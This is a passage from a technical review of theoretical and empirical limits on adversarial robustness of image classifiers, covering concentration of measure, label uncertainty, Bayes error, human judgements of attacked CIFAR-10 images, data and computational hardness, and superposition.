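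A finite sample can also look far more separated than its distribution. Bhagoji and colleagues' exact result for Gaussian classes lets us calculate how much. Suppose two equally common classes follow standard Gaussian distributions centered at μ and −μ. For an ℓ2 perturbation budget ε of up to ‖μ‖, the lowest possible error is 1 − Φ(‖μ‖ − ε). With ‖μ‖ = 2, this error is 16% at a budget of 1 and 50%, the same as guessing, at a budget of 2.

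In 784 dimensions, however, two random points from opposite classes are about 40 apart. A sample of any realistic size would contain no such pair closer than 4, so the matching would give an error of zero at both budgets. Almost all of the distance between samples comes from the 783 directions that carry no information about the class.

The minimum error on a sample is, on average, no higher than the true minimum, because the best classifier for the whole distribution is only one of the candidates and another may fit the sample better by chance. Any unavoidable errors that a matching finds are therefore evidence of a real limit. If it finds none, some function can score 100% on those images, but the limit for new images remains unknown.

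Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect robustness on the distribution, but argue that any close pairs are rare enough not to appear in the test sets. The Gaussian example shows that new images can be ambiguous without being close to any earlier image, so the rarity of close pairs does not establish robustness on the distribution.

Before computing the SVHN distance, Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images, two of them duplicates with different labels and the third very noisy. Restricted ImageNet contained three duplicate pairs and two very noisy images. A classifier must misclassify one image in each pair of duplicates with different labels, even with no perturbation.

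## Label uncertainty and the errors that classifiers make

The robustness limit of 93.7% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 comes from a half-space, the region on one side of a flat cut through pixel values. The search that found this half-space used no labels. Zhang and Evans accept that the limit holds for every imperfect classifier, but they object that this includes absurd classifiers, so the limit may be far higher than the robustness that training can achieve. They propose a tighter limit for classifiers whose errors fall where real classifiers tend to make them.

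### Errors far from the class boundary

Zhang and Evans's example has two equally common classes, which follow Gaussian distributions of equal variance centred at −θ and θ. The correct label depends only on which centre is closer. They prove that, under the ℓ2 norm, the error region that grows least is a half-space at the far end of one class. If α is small, this half-space and the class boundary are on opposite sides of that class's centre.

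Suppose the standard deviation is 1 and an error region of probability α takes a share a of one class and a share b of the other, so that a + b = 2α. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for each class separately, so the ε-expansion has probability at least

½ Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + ε) + ½ Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) + ε).

This sum is largest when a = b and falls as the split becomes more unequal. A half-space at the far end of one class has the most unequal split possible and attains the bound.

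The table compares three error regions of probability 5% when the centres are 4 apart and the budget is 1.

| Error region | Share of each class | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Far end of one class, starting 3.28 from the class boundary | 10% and almost none | 19.5% |
| Half-space that cuts both classes equally | 5% and 5% | 26.0% |
| Strip along the class boundary, 0.74 wide | 8% and 2% | 27.7% |

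The strip is the error region of a classifier whose boundary has the right direction but lies 0.74 too far to one side. This kind of mistake is easy to make with limited data. A classifier with the first error region would need to classify every borderline input correctly and fail only on inputs deep inside one class. The neighbours of those inputs all have the same label, so even copying the label of the nearest training example would classify them correctly. The limit for this distribution is 80.5%, but the classifier with the misplaced boundary reaches only 72.3%.

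### A score for disagreement with people

Photographs have no known class boundary, so Zhang and Evans use human disagreement to find the inputs that a classifier is likely to get wrong. Let η(x) be the distribution of labels that people give to image x, and let c(x) be the label assigned in the dataset. The label uncertainty of the image is

1 − η(x)_c(x) + the largest η(x)_y among the other labels y.

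| Image | Share choosing the assigned label | Largest share for another label | Label uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees with the dataset | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| People are divided | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The dataset's label is wrong | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The score ranges from 0 to 2 and exceeds 1 exactly when another label is more popular than the assigned one. The label uncertainty of a region is the average score of the inputs in it, weighted by their probability.

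The human judgements come from CIFAR-10H, a dataset that gives a distribution of human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) published it in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They intended it for training, and report that networks trained on these distributions generalise and resist attacks better than networks trained on single labels.

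More than 80% of the test images have a label uncertainty below 0.1, so people mostly agree with the dataset's labels. Zhang and Evans report that about 2% of the images are above 0.7 and about 400 are above 1.2. These figures cannot both be right, because 400 images would be 4% of the set. The images they print with uncertainty near 1.0 are hard to recognise, and those with the highest uncertainty appear to be mislabelled.

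### Which images networks get wrong

Zhang and Evans trained five network architectures normally and two adversarially, and measured the label uncertainty of the misclassified test images at regular stages of training. As a network became more accurate, the average label uncertainty of its remaining errors rose. For the leading robust networks on RobustBench, this average was between 0.17 and 0.23, whatever the norm or training method, compared with less than 0.1 for all test images.

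Networks therefore make more errors on images that people disagree about. But most of the errors are on images that people find fairly clear. If more than a third of the errors scored 0.7 or more, the average would be higher than 0.23.

Zhang and Evans tested how much images with uncertain labels contribute to a classifier's errors under attack. They took an adversarially trained network from Carmon and colleagues (2019) and let it abstain on the 2% of test images with label uncertainty above 0.7. Its accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 89.7% to 90.3%, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. The gain in robust accuracy was close to the maximum possible, since robust accuracy would have reached 60.7% if the network had failed on every skipped image.

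Based on these percentages, the network failed under attack on about 170 of the 200 skipped images, a rate of 85%, compared with 40.5% for the whole test set. But it failed on 4,050 images in total, so these most uncertain images account for only about 4% of its failures. At least half of the failures must be on images that score below 0.1, because fewer than 2,000 images score higher.

Using abstention in practice would require a way to recognise uncertain images without asking people. Zhang and Evans tried confident learning, which uses a trained network's predicted probabilities to flag probable label errors. Over 30% of the images it flagged had a label uncertainty of zero. When they used it to find images with label uncertainty above 0.5, at least three quarters of the images it selected were wrong at every setting.

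### Limits with a label constraint

The tighter limit comes from minimising the probability of the ε-expansion of A over all sets A with μ(A) ≥ α and label uncertainty of at least γ. Setting γ = 0 removes the label uncertainty condition and gives the ordinary concentration function.

The accompanying theorem states that one minus this smallest probability is the highest robustness of any classifier that has risk at least α and an error region with label uncertainty at least γ. The proof follows the one for the unconstrained limit. The new limit cannot be higher than the old one because the label uncertainty condition only removes sets from consideration.

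Zhang and Evans estimated the limit by searching on half of the CIFAR-10 test images and measuring on the other half. Their algorithm adapts Mahloujifar and colleagues' ball-based search. It uses hypercubes instead of balls for the ℓ∞ norm and discards any piece whose images have an average label uncertainty below γ. They set γ to 0.17, the low end of the range they had measured for leading robust networks.

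The table shows their limits for α = 0.05, averaged over five random splits, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Norm and budget | Limit without the label condition | Limit with γ = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 93.9% (0.3) | 92.6% (1.1) |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 92.4% (0.3) | 91.0% (1.0) |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 87.9% (1.2) | 83.8% (2.4) |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 93.5% (0.7) | 91.7% (0.5) |
| ℓ2, 1.0 | 92.2% (0.6) | 87.8% (0.6) |
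| ℓ2, 1.5 | 91.8% (0.7) | 82.9% (2.5) |

At the usual budgets of 8/255 and 0.5, the label condition lowers the limit by less than two percentage points. Zhang and Evans find a larger effect at the error rates typical of robust networks at the time. For a clean error of about 8% at 8/255, they estimate a limit of about 82% with the label condition and 90% without it. The best network with that error rate had a robust accuracy of 66%.

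On these figures, 8 of the network's 34 percentage points of error under attack are ordinary errors, 2 come from concentration, 8 come from the label condition and 16 remain unexplained. Zhang and Evans conclude that uncertain inputs may explain the vulnerability of robust networks better than concentration does. The label condition does account for more of the error than concentration, but the two together account for less than what remains unexplained.

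Even those 8 points are uncertain, because a better search could raise the limit. Without the label condition, the algorithm's limit at 8/255 is 1.4 points below the 93.7% that Prescott and colleagues obtained from half-spaces, and at 16/255 it is 4.8 points below. The search is therefore known to fall short by about as much as the measured effect of the labels under the ℓ∞ norm. Zhang and Evans's method does not rule out robustness above 82% at 8% clean error, although they describe that figure as the most one can hope for.

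They also prove that label uncertainty measured on a sample is close to its true value. If the sample gives the probability of every set in the family to within δ, and the human label distributions have an average ℓ1 error of δ_η, the error in a region's label uncertainty is at most

(4δ + δ_η)/(α − δ).

The printed theorem has one inequality reversed, but the proof supports this version. Dividing by α makes the guarantee weak for small error regions. With α = 0.05 and perfect human data, keeping the error in label uncertainty to at most 0.05 would require a δ of about 0.0006, or three images out of 5,000. Even with unlimited images, an average error of 0.0085 in the human distributions could shift the result by 0.17, which is equal to γ.

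### Where the threshold comes from

The value of γ comes from existing classifiers, so the limit depends partly on those classifiers and not only on the task. The theorem, and therefore its 82% limit, would not apply to a future classifier whose errors had an average label uncertainty of 0.10.

Zhang and Evans justify the choice by the pattern in their measurements. When an image has high label uncertainty, its assigned label fits people's judgements badly, so any method that learns from labelled examples should get it wrong more often. They found this in every architecture and training method they tested. Label uncertainty also rose with accuracy, which supports their choice because it suggests that better classifiers will meet the condition more easily. The same objection applies to α, which researchers also choose to match existing error rates, and the limit is again useful only for classifiers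 that resemble present ones.

A more serious weakness is that the condition restricts only an average. A region averages 0.17 if one image in ten scores 1.7 and people agree completely on the other nine. Most of its images could then be as far from any class boundary as the half-space in the two-Gaussian example. The condition excludes some absurd error regions, but a region that meets it can still differ from the errors a real network makes.

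### Bayes error

Label uncertainty affects the limit above through the choice of error region. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, by Zhang and Sun, treats ambiguity as a direct source of error. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can have when the same input may belong to more than one class. If 10% of the pictures that look exactly like a certain blurred cat are really dogs, every classifier must misclassify some of those pictures.

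Zhang and Sun argue that robustness increases the Bayes error. A robust classifier has to extend each input's label to everything within the perturbation budget, which blurs each class's distribution over that distance. They prove that this blurring never reduces the Bayes error. On Chan, a synthetic two-dimensional dataset, a budget of 0.15 raised the error from 5.4% to 9.7%.

One of Zhang and Sun's theorems counts an input as non-robust if there is any doubt about its label. They report that more than a third of CIFAR-10 images received differing labels in CIFAR-10H. If that disagreement reflects real doubt about the class, the theorem caps robustness at about two thirds, even with a perturbation budget of zero. This limit clearly does not apply to accuracy as benchmarks measure it, since ordinary networks classify 99.5% of the test images correctly. Zhang and Sun recognise the difference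 and give a second formula for the usual measure, which compares the output with the original image's label.

For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the second formula gives an upper bound of 67.49% on certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which one can prove that no perturbation within the budget succeeds. Certified training had reportedly reached 62.84% by 2023, which would leave little room for improvement.

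However, the formula can set the bound too low. It blurs the inputs by the budget and then requires the blurred inputs to withstand attacks of that same budget. Suppose that every input in one class is 0, every input in the other is 2.5, and the budget is 1. A classifier with its threshold at 1.25 is right on every input under every attack within the budget, but the formula gives a bound of 75%.

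The CIFAR-10 figure also depends on kernel density estimation, which approximates the distribution of a class by placing a smooth bump on each sampled image. In 3,072 dimensions, the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on the width of the bumps, and smoothing can make the classes look too close. Yang and colleagues found no two differently labelled training images close enough to conflict at 2/255, which suggests less overlap, although a finite sample can make classes look too well separated.

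Results for actual classifiers cast doubt on the supposed maximum of 67.49%. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) certified networks that take a majority vote over noisy copies of each image, reaching a certified accuracy of 81% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and 63% at 0.5. Every ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.435, so the second result guarantees at least 63% at 2/255. A straight line between the two results would give about 68% at 0.435, slightly above the supposed maximum. These guarantees hold with high probability, while those Zhang and Sun consider are deterministic, but a true limit on robustness would apply to both.

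*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extends the argument to classifiers that need to be right on most perturbations of an input instead of all. It relates their minimum error to the Bayes error for full robustness to much smaller perturbations, so the weaker requirement allows higher accuracy.

### Attacked images that people misread

CIFAR-10H records what people see in the original images, but an attack may turn a clear image into an ambiguous one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), using a network with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. They asked three people and GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that the network misclassified.

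On average, the three people classified about 64% of these images correctly, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. The people's accuracy was 25% lower than on the unattacked versions of the same images, which they saw afterwards. Assuming they would also correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, or about 280, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Most of the others showed no clear object.

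These 280 images are evidence against truth proximity, the assumption that no change within the budget alters the true label. For nearly 3% of the test set, the attack seems to have produced an image that people would place in another class. A benchmark counts the network's answer as an error because it keeps the original label, but the answer would be correct under the error-region definition. The remaining invalid images fit neither definition well, since the error-region definition assumes that every input has one correct label.

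Some of the 727 images were probably unclear before the attack, because the people also made errors on the unattacked versions. Other attacks might produce more invalid images, including from the 7,371 that the network classified correctly. The attacks targeted the network, so 90.46% does not measure how well people would withstand attacks designed to fool them. All three people were members of the research team, and a larger group might judge the images differently.

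Invalid images explain only part of the network's failures. Removing them from the test set raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Of the images that fooled the network, 1,902 (72%) were still recognisable by the study's rule.

The same paper estimates a ceiling on robust accuracy in a different way. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula for the loss under attack. The formula has one term that shrinks as the network grows, one that shrinks as the training set grows, and a constant that is unaffected by either size. They let the constant depend on the quality of the generated images. With images of perfect quality, the fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%.

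They consider this consistent with the human estimate of 90.46%. The agreement could be a coincidence, because the human figure depends on which network the attack targeted, and the ceiling is an extrapolation. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while their largest training run used somewhat more than 10²¹. The ceiling is also specific to one family of networks and one style of adversarial training, so a different method could have a different ceiling.

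## Why robust classifiers may exist and not be found by training

On CIFAR-10, concentration permits a robustness of about 94% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but the most robust network in Bunzel's list reaches only 75%. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) listed four possible reasons why all known learning methods produce vulnerable classifiers: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They doubted the first, because people seem to classify images robustly and with few errors. The low measured concentration of image datasets also removes one argument that no robust classifier exists.

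The gap may therefore come from too few training examples, the amount of computation needed to find a robust classifier, or a bias in neural networks and the way they learn. Researchers have proved that each of these can prevent robust learning in some artificial setting. The evidence from natural images is much more uneven.

### Too few examples

A robust classifier may take more examples to learn than an accurate one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for two equally common Gaussian classes in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ. θ has ℓ2 length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise in each coordinate is larger, with a standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4), but a classifier that knows θ can average it out over all d coordinates. The learner has to estimate θ from examples.

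One training example is enough to reach an error rate of 1% on unperturbed inputs. Under an ℓ∞ attack with a constant budget ε of up to 1/4, a learner that averages its examples reaches the same error rate with a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. This is close to the minimum for any algorithm, because with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, the error rate under attack is close to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

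With 3,072 coordinates and σ = 4.78, a learner that uses a single example as its estimate of θ misclassifies 1% of new inputs. That estimate is mostly noise, and an attacker who can shift each coordinate by up to 0.25 raises the error rate to 48% by pushing every coordinate against its estimated weight. Averaging five examples reduces the error rate under attack to 0.5%. A robust classifier exists however many examples the learner has, because a learner that knew θ would make practically no errors against an attacker with the same limit.

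The proof that every algorithm needs more examples uses one attack. Let z be the best estimate of θ that the examples allow. The attacker subtracts z from every input of the class centred at θ and adds z to every input of the other class. Given only those examples, the two classes now have the same distribution, so no classifier learned from them can tell the classes apart. The attack stays within the budget as long as no coordinate of z exceeds ε in absolute value. With more examples, z grows towards θ and the attack exceeds the budget.

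In this model, robust learning takes a modest number of examples at the size of real images. At ε = 0.25, it takes five examples instead of one in 3,072 dimensions, and about 14 in 150,528 dimensions. The explicit lower bound is weaker and does not constrain a learner with one example until around a million dimensions. The theorem shows that robust learning can need more data, but not how much more it needs for photographs.

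A shortage of examples could also be fixed in principle. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved that if each of N possible pairs of class distributions has a robust classifier, a number of examples proportional to log N is enough to find one. For the Gaussian classes above, that number is of order d. However, their algorithm compares all the candidate classifiers, which may take exponential time.

The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all −1 or 1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of −1 and 1 undoes every ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1, so a single example is enough. MNIST is close to this case because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. Adding a rounding step to an MNIST network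 greatly reduced the number of images it needed, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

Their experiments on photographs give the best evidence that training misses robust classifiers because it has too little data. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified its training images almost perfectly under attack, but reached only 47% on attacked test images. As the SVHN training set grew to more than 600,000 images, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. Bartoldson and colleagues later found that robustness kept improving as they added generated images to the training data.

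More data may not close the whole gap, since their fitted curve levels off at about 90%. A shortage of examples also cannot explain why Dai and colleagues' networks made errors on the training images.

### Too much computation

Even with enough examples, finding a robust classifier could take too long. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task for which a simple linear classifier is accurate and a modest number of examples determines a robust classifier. However, a learner that can query only approximate averages over the data, not individual examples, needs exponentially many queries to become robust on this task, even to small perturbations. This restriction covers most known methods, including stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks.

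Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, removed the restriction to averages by assuming that a standard cryptographic problem is hard. Their task uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches n random bits into 2n bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random ones:

1. An input of class 0 is a 0 followed by an output of the generator. An input of class 1 is a 1 followed by 2n random bits.
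2. The first bit gives away the class, so an accurate classifier is trivial to learn.
3. An attacker sets the first bit to 0 in every input. The classifier must now tell the generator's outputs from random bits, which no efficient learner can do.
4. A robust classifier exists all the same. The generator has at most 2ⁿ outputs among 2²ⁿ strings, so a random string is almost never close to one.

This generator also has a trapdoor, a secret number that makes its outputs easy to recognise. A classifier with the trapdoor built in is efficient, but the training examples do not reveal the trapdoor.

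In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019), Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan noticed a weakness in this construction. The trapdoor recognises only exact outputs, so if an attacker flips some of the bits, the classifier has to try every combination of flips. With 2,000 bits there are 1.3 billion ways to flip three of them and about 3 × 10²⁶ ways to flip ten. They repaired the task with error-correcting codes, which add enough redundancy to recover the original bits. The repaired task has an efficient classifier that withstands changes to an eighth of all bits, but no efficient learner can find a classifier that does better than guessing under attack. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. They also constructed tasks for which robust classifiers exist but are all too slow to use.

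None of this shows that image classification is such a task. The constructions combine a fragile clue, the first bit, with a robust clue that cryptography hides. People can usually still read clues in attacked photographs, so an efficient robust classifier probably exists. That doesn't establish whether a computer could learn one from 50,000 labelled images.

Degwekar and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt. They prove that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn would yield a one-way function and, under some further natural conditions, a weak form of public-key cryptography. They would be very surprised if image classification yielded either. They suggest that natural tasks may have learnable robust classifiers and that researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

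Their optimism depends on a strict definition of "hard to learn", in which a single efficient attacker reduces every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. CIFAR-10 does not meet that definition at 8/255, because networks reach 75% robust accuracy, while guessing gives 10%. The result therefore does not apply to the remaining gap from 75% to 94%, which could still be computationally hard to close without providing any cryptography. The only direct evidence about computation on photographs is Bartoldson and colleagues' extrapolated figure of 10³⁰ operations for human-level robustness.

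### Networks with random weights

Other research looks for the cause in the networks themselves. Several theorems show that networks have adversarial examples even before training, when their weights are random.

The simplest case is a linear function w·x with d independent standard Gaussian weights, applied to an input of length √d. The distance from the input to the boundary where the function changes sign is |w·x| divided by the length of w, which averages about 0.8 in any high dimension. In 3,072 dimensions the input has length 55, so a change of 1.4% of that length is typically enough to flip the sign. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends this to deep networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is nearly linear around a given input if it has random weights, a constant number of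 layers and widths that do not differ too extremely. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022), Montanari and Wu dropped the restriction on width, allowed many other kinds of unit, and proved that a step along the network's gradient finds an adversarial example with high probability.

Amit Daniely's 2025 paper, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, replaces these calculations with a short argument about rotations. Its simplest version concerns units for which negating the input negates the output:

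1. Rotating a random Gaussian weight matrix leaves its distribution unchanged. Choosing a network at random and keeping the image fixed is therefore equivalent to keeping the network fixed and rotating the image at random.
2. Negating an image negates the network's output. The output is therefore at least zero on half or more of the rotated images, and at most zero on half or more.
3. By the isoperimetric inequality for rotations, almost every rotated image is close to both of these sets.
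4. The original image is therefore very likely to be close to one for which the output has the opposite sign.

The theorem relies on concentration in the network's random weights. It holds for any fixed image, whether or not the dataset is concentrated, so random networks can be vulnerable even though the concentration measured on MNIST and CIFAR-10 is low.

For a network whose first layer connects every unit to the whole image, the theorem guarantees with 99% probability that a change of 23% of the image's length is enough in 3,072 dimensions, and that 3.4% is enough in 150,528. The guarantee is weaker for convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in the image. For these layers, the rotation acts on the channels at each position, and the bound is useful only if there are many channels. A colour photograph has three channels per pixel, so the theorem gives no useful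 bound for a convolutional layer applied directly to pixels in the usual way.

### What ordinary training selects

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that training a network with two layers of weights can lead to a vulnerable network even though a robust one exists. The proof assumes that the training examples have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. If the training loss becomes small enough, gradient descent with infinitely small steps approaches a network that meets the standard conditions for having the smallest weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 for its correct label. Every network that meets these conditions is vulnerable.

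A dataset of 261 perpendicular images in 784 dimensions, each of length 28, illustrates why training may miss a robust classifier. A robust network can give each image its own unit, which responds to none of the other images. Flipping a label then takes a change of at least 14. A linear function can also score every image correctly by adding the images together, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other, but a change of 1.73 along this sum flips any of the labels. The sum of the squared weights is about 520 for the robust network and 2.3 for the linear function, so a preference for small weights favours the more vulnerable linear function.

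In the theorem, as in the example, one perturbation works for all the training images, apart from its sign. Its length is of order √(d/m) for m images. Because it depends only on the training set, it also transfers between networks.

The conditions exclude real image sets. If the largest correlation between two images were 0.1, the theorem would cover at most three images in 784 dimensions, and most pairs of photographs are more correlated than that. Vardi and colleagues extended the proof to larger datasets in which few examples have exactly the minimum score. In their experiments, the same kind of perturbation flipped almost all labels even when the examples far outnumbered the dimensions.

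The result concerns ordinary training, which leaves networks with almost no robustness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The network that reaches 75% was trained adversarially, with an objective that penalises errors on attacked images, so we can conclude little from the theorem about the remaining gap. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to separate two spheres, a task that a simple threshold on the norm solves, so those networks' failures also come from the networks or their training.

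### Network size and the universal law of robustness

Training may fail to find a robust classifier because the networks are too small. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) shows that if a function with p parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions with error below the level of the label noise, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(nd/p), ignoring logarithmic factors. A large Lipschitz constant means that small changes to the input can have large effects on the output. Fitting the examples smoothly therefore takes about nd parameters, although about n are enough to fit them at all.

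The proof needs three assumptions: the parameters must not be too large, the labels must contain noise, and the inputs must satisfy an isoperimetric condition. For inputs scaled to a typical length of 1, that condition requires every function f with Lipschitz constant L to stay close to its mean:

P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant. A smooth function is then so nearly constant that it has a probability of only about exp(−nd/L²) of fitting n random labels. A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least of order nd/L².

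The law therefore assumes concentration of measure, which the measurements on images call into question. The growth that Mahloujifar and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm implies that pixel values vary in some direction by roughly a third of an image's typical length. With c near 1, the condition in 3,072 dimensions would allow only about 1/55 of that length, so the dataset as a whole does not meet it. The law also covers mixtures of distributions that each meet the condition, such as one for each kind of picture, but the published measurements do not separate such components.

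Bubeck and Sellke suggest using a smaller "effective dimension" for real images and call the resulting estimates highly speculative. With an effective dimension of 15 to 150 for MNIST, the law requires 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped at about 2 × 10⁵ parameters and was still rising at 3 × 10⁶. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension in the thousands, which gives 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, at least ten times more than the robust networks of the time had. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would require only 6 × 10⁸ parameters, a size those networks had already reached.

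Later work weakens the case for such large networks. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the condition on the inputs and finds that a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough on a general distribution. *Does Order Matter* (2026) summarises further extensions, including one from squared error to the losses that classifiers commonly use. All of these results give a minimum network size for fitting the training data smoothly, but they do not show that training a network of that size would make it robust on new images.

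### Noise around a single image

Concentration theorems do apply exactly to one distribution that involves real images, the noisy copies made by adding Gaussian noise to a photograph. These copies follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the photograph, whatever the distribution of photographs may be. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to connect errors under random noise with adversarial examples.

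Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate and the network misclassifies a share μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, this distance is 0.23, while a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is typically 5.5 from the original. To keep half of the copies more than 0.5 from every error, the network would have to misclassify fewer than 3 in 10 million of them. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the five networks that Ford and colleagues tested came close to the largest distance their error rates allow.

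The inequality applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean photograph at the centre. If the error region is a half-space, however, the distance from the clean photograph to the nearest error is also −σΦ⁻¹(μ). Ford and colleagues found that most test images came close to this prediction, but it can fail badly for a single image. With σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda as a miniature poodle, so the predicted distance to the nearest error was 0.246. One attack found an error classified as a miniature poodle at 0.189, but another found a different wrong class at 0.024.

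The prediction also failed for the adversarially trained MNIST network of Madry and colleagues, which withstood small attacks better than an ordinary network but made no fewer errors in noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved robustness to both. So for photographs, vulnerability to attack and errors in noise largely go together. The remaining question is why networks make errors in noise, which the geometry does not explain.

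Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) emphasise in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* that random noise can miss the errors that an attack finds. They trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found adversarial examples for about 90% of test images. For each of these images, they tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to 2, 5 and 10 times the length of the attack. The table compares their results with the error rate for a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions.

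| Largest noise length, as a multiple of the attack's | Share of noisy copies beyond a flat boundary | Images misclassified at least once in 2,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 10⁻¹⁹⁴ | 0.17% |
| 5 | about 10⁻²⁹ | 2.57% |
| 10 | about 10⁻⁸ | 40.57% |

A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary, so very little of the noise moves an image toward it. On a flat boundary, noise has to be about 24 times as long as the attack before 1% of the noisy copies cross it. Ford and colleagues studied this range, which explains how both papers can be right.

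However, the values in the last column are far higher than a flat boundary at the stated distance would produce. At ten times the attack's length, the difference would disappear if the attacks were about 1.6 times longer than necessary. Otherwise, the noise must have reached errors in other directions. The two papers also disagree about whether training on noisy images helps. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved robustness to attacks, while Sutton and colleagues found little improvement and a large loss of accuracy.

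### Superposition as a rival explanation

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a cause of adversarial examples that does not depend on concentration in the data or the weights. A network represents features, such as a texture or a shape, as directions in its activation space. In superposition, it stores more features than this space has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular and each feature slightly activates others. This does little harm on typical images because few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many features so that their small effects on one target feature add up, and can repeat this at every layer.

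They tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition. It also made the networks more vulnerable, except for a dip where pairs of features share one direction with opposite signs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and it roughly halved the average interference between features in the networks they compared. In this artificial setting, superposition and vulnerability appear to affect each other.

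The evidence from photographs is less direct, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real network. Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18 networks that others had trained on ImageNet to different levels of robustness. They fitted sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a network's activations from a small number of features. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But adversarial training might instead make the activations vary in fewer directions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct.

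The average number of active features in the last group of layers also rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under a strong multi-step attack, but only to 128 under a weaker single-step attack. Superposition predicts the large increase, but unusual inputs of any kind might activate more features, and the comparison includes no images with random changes of the same size.

Gorton and Lewis accept that other causes may contribute and that they cannot say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition. If superposition is a main cause, a network of a given size can become more robust by giving it up, but can then store fewer features. Larger networks should also be more robust, as Bartoldson and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. But the universal law of robustness also links robustness to size, so that finding does not distinguish between the two accounts. Reducing superposition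 in a trained image network, without adversarial training, would be a more direct test.
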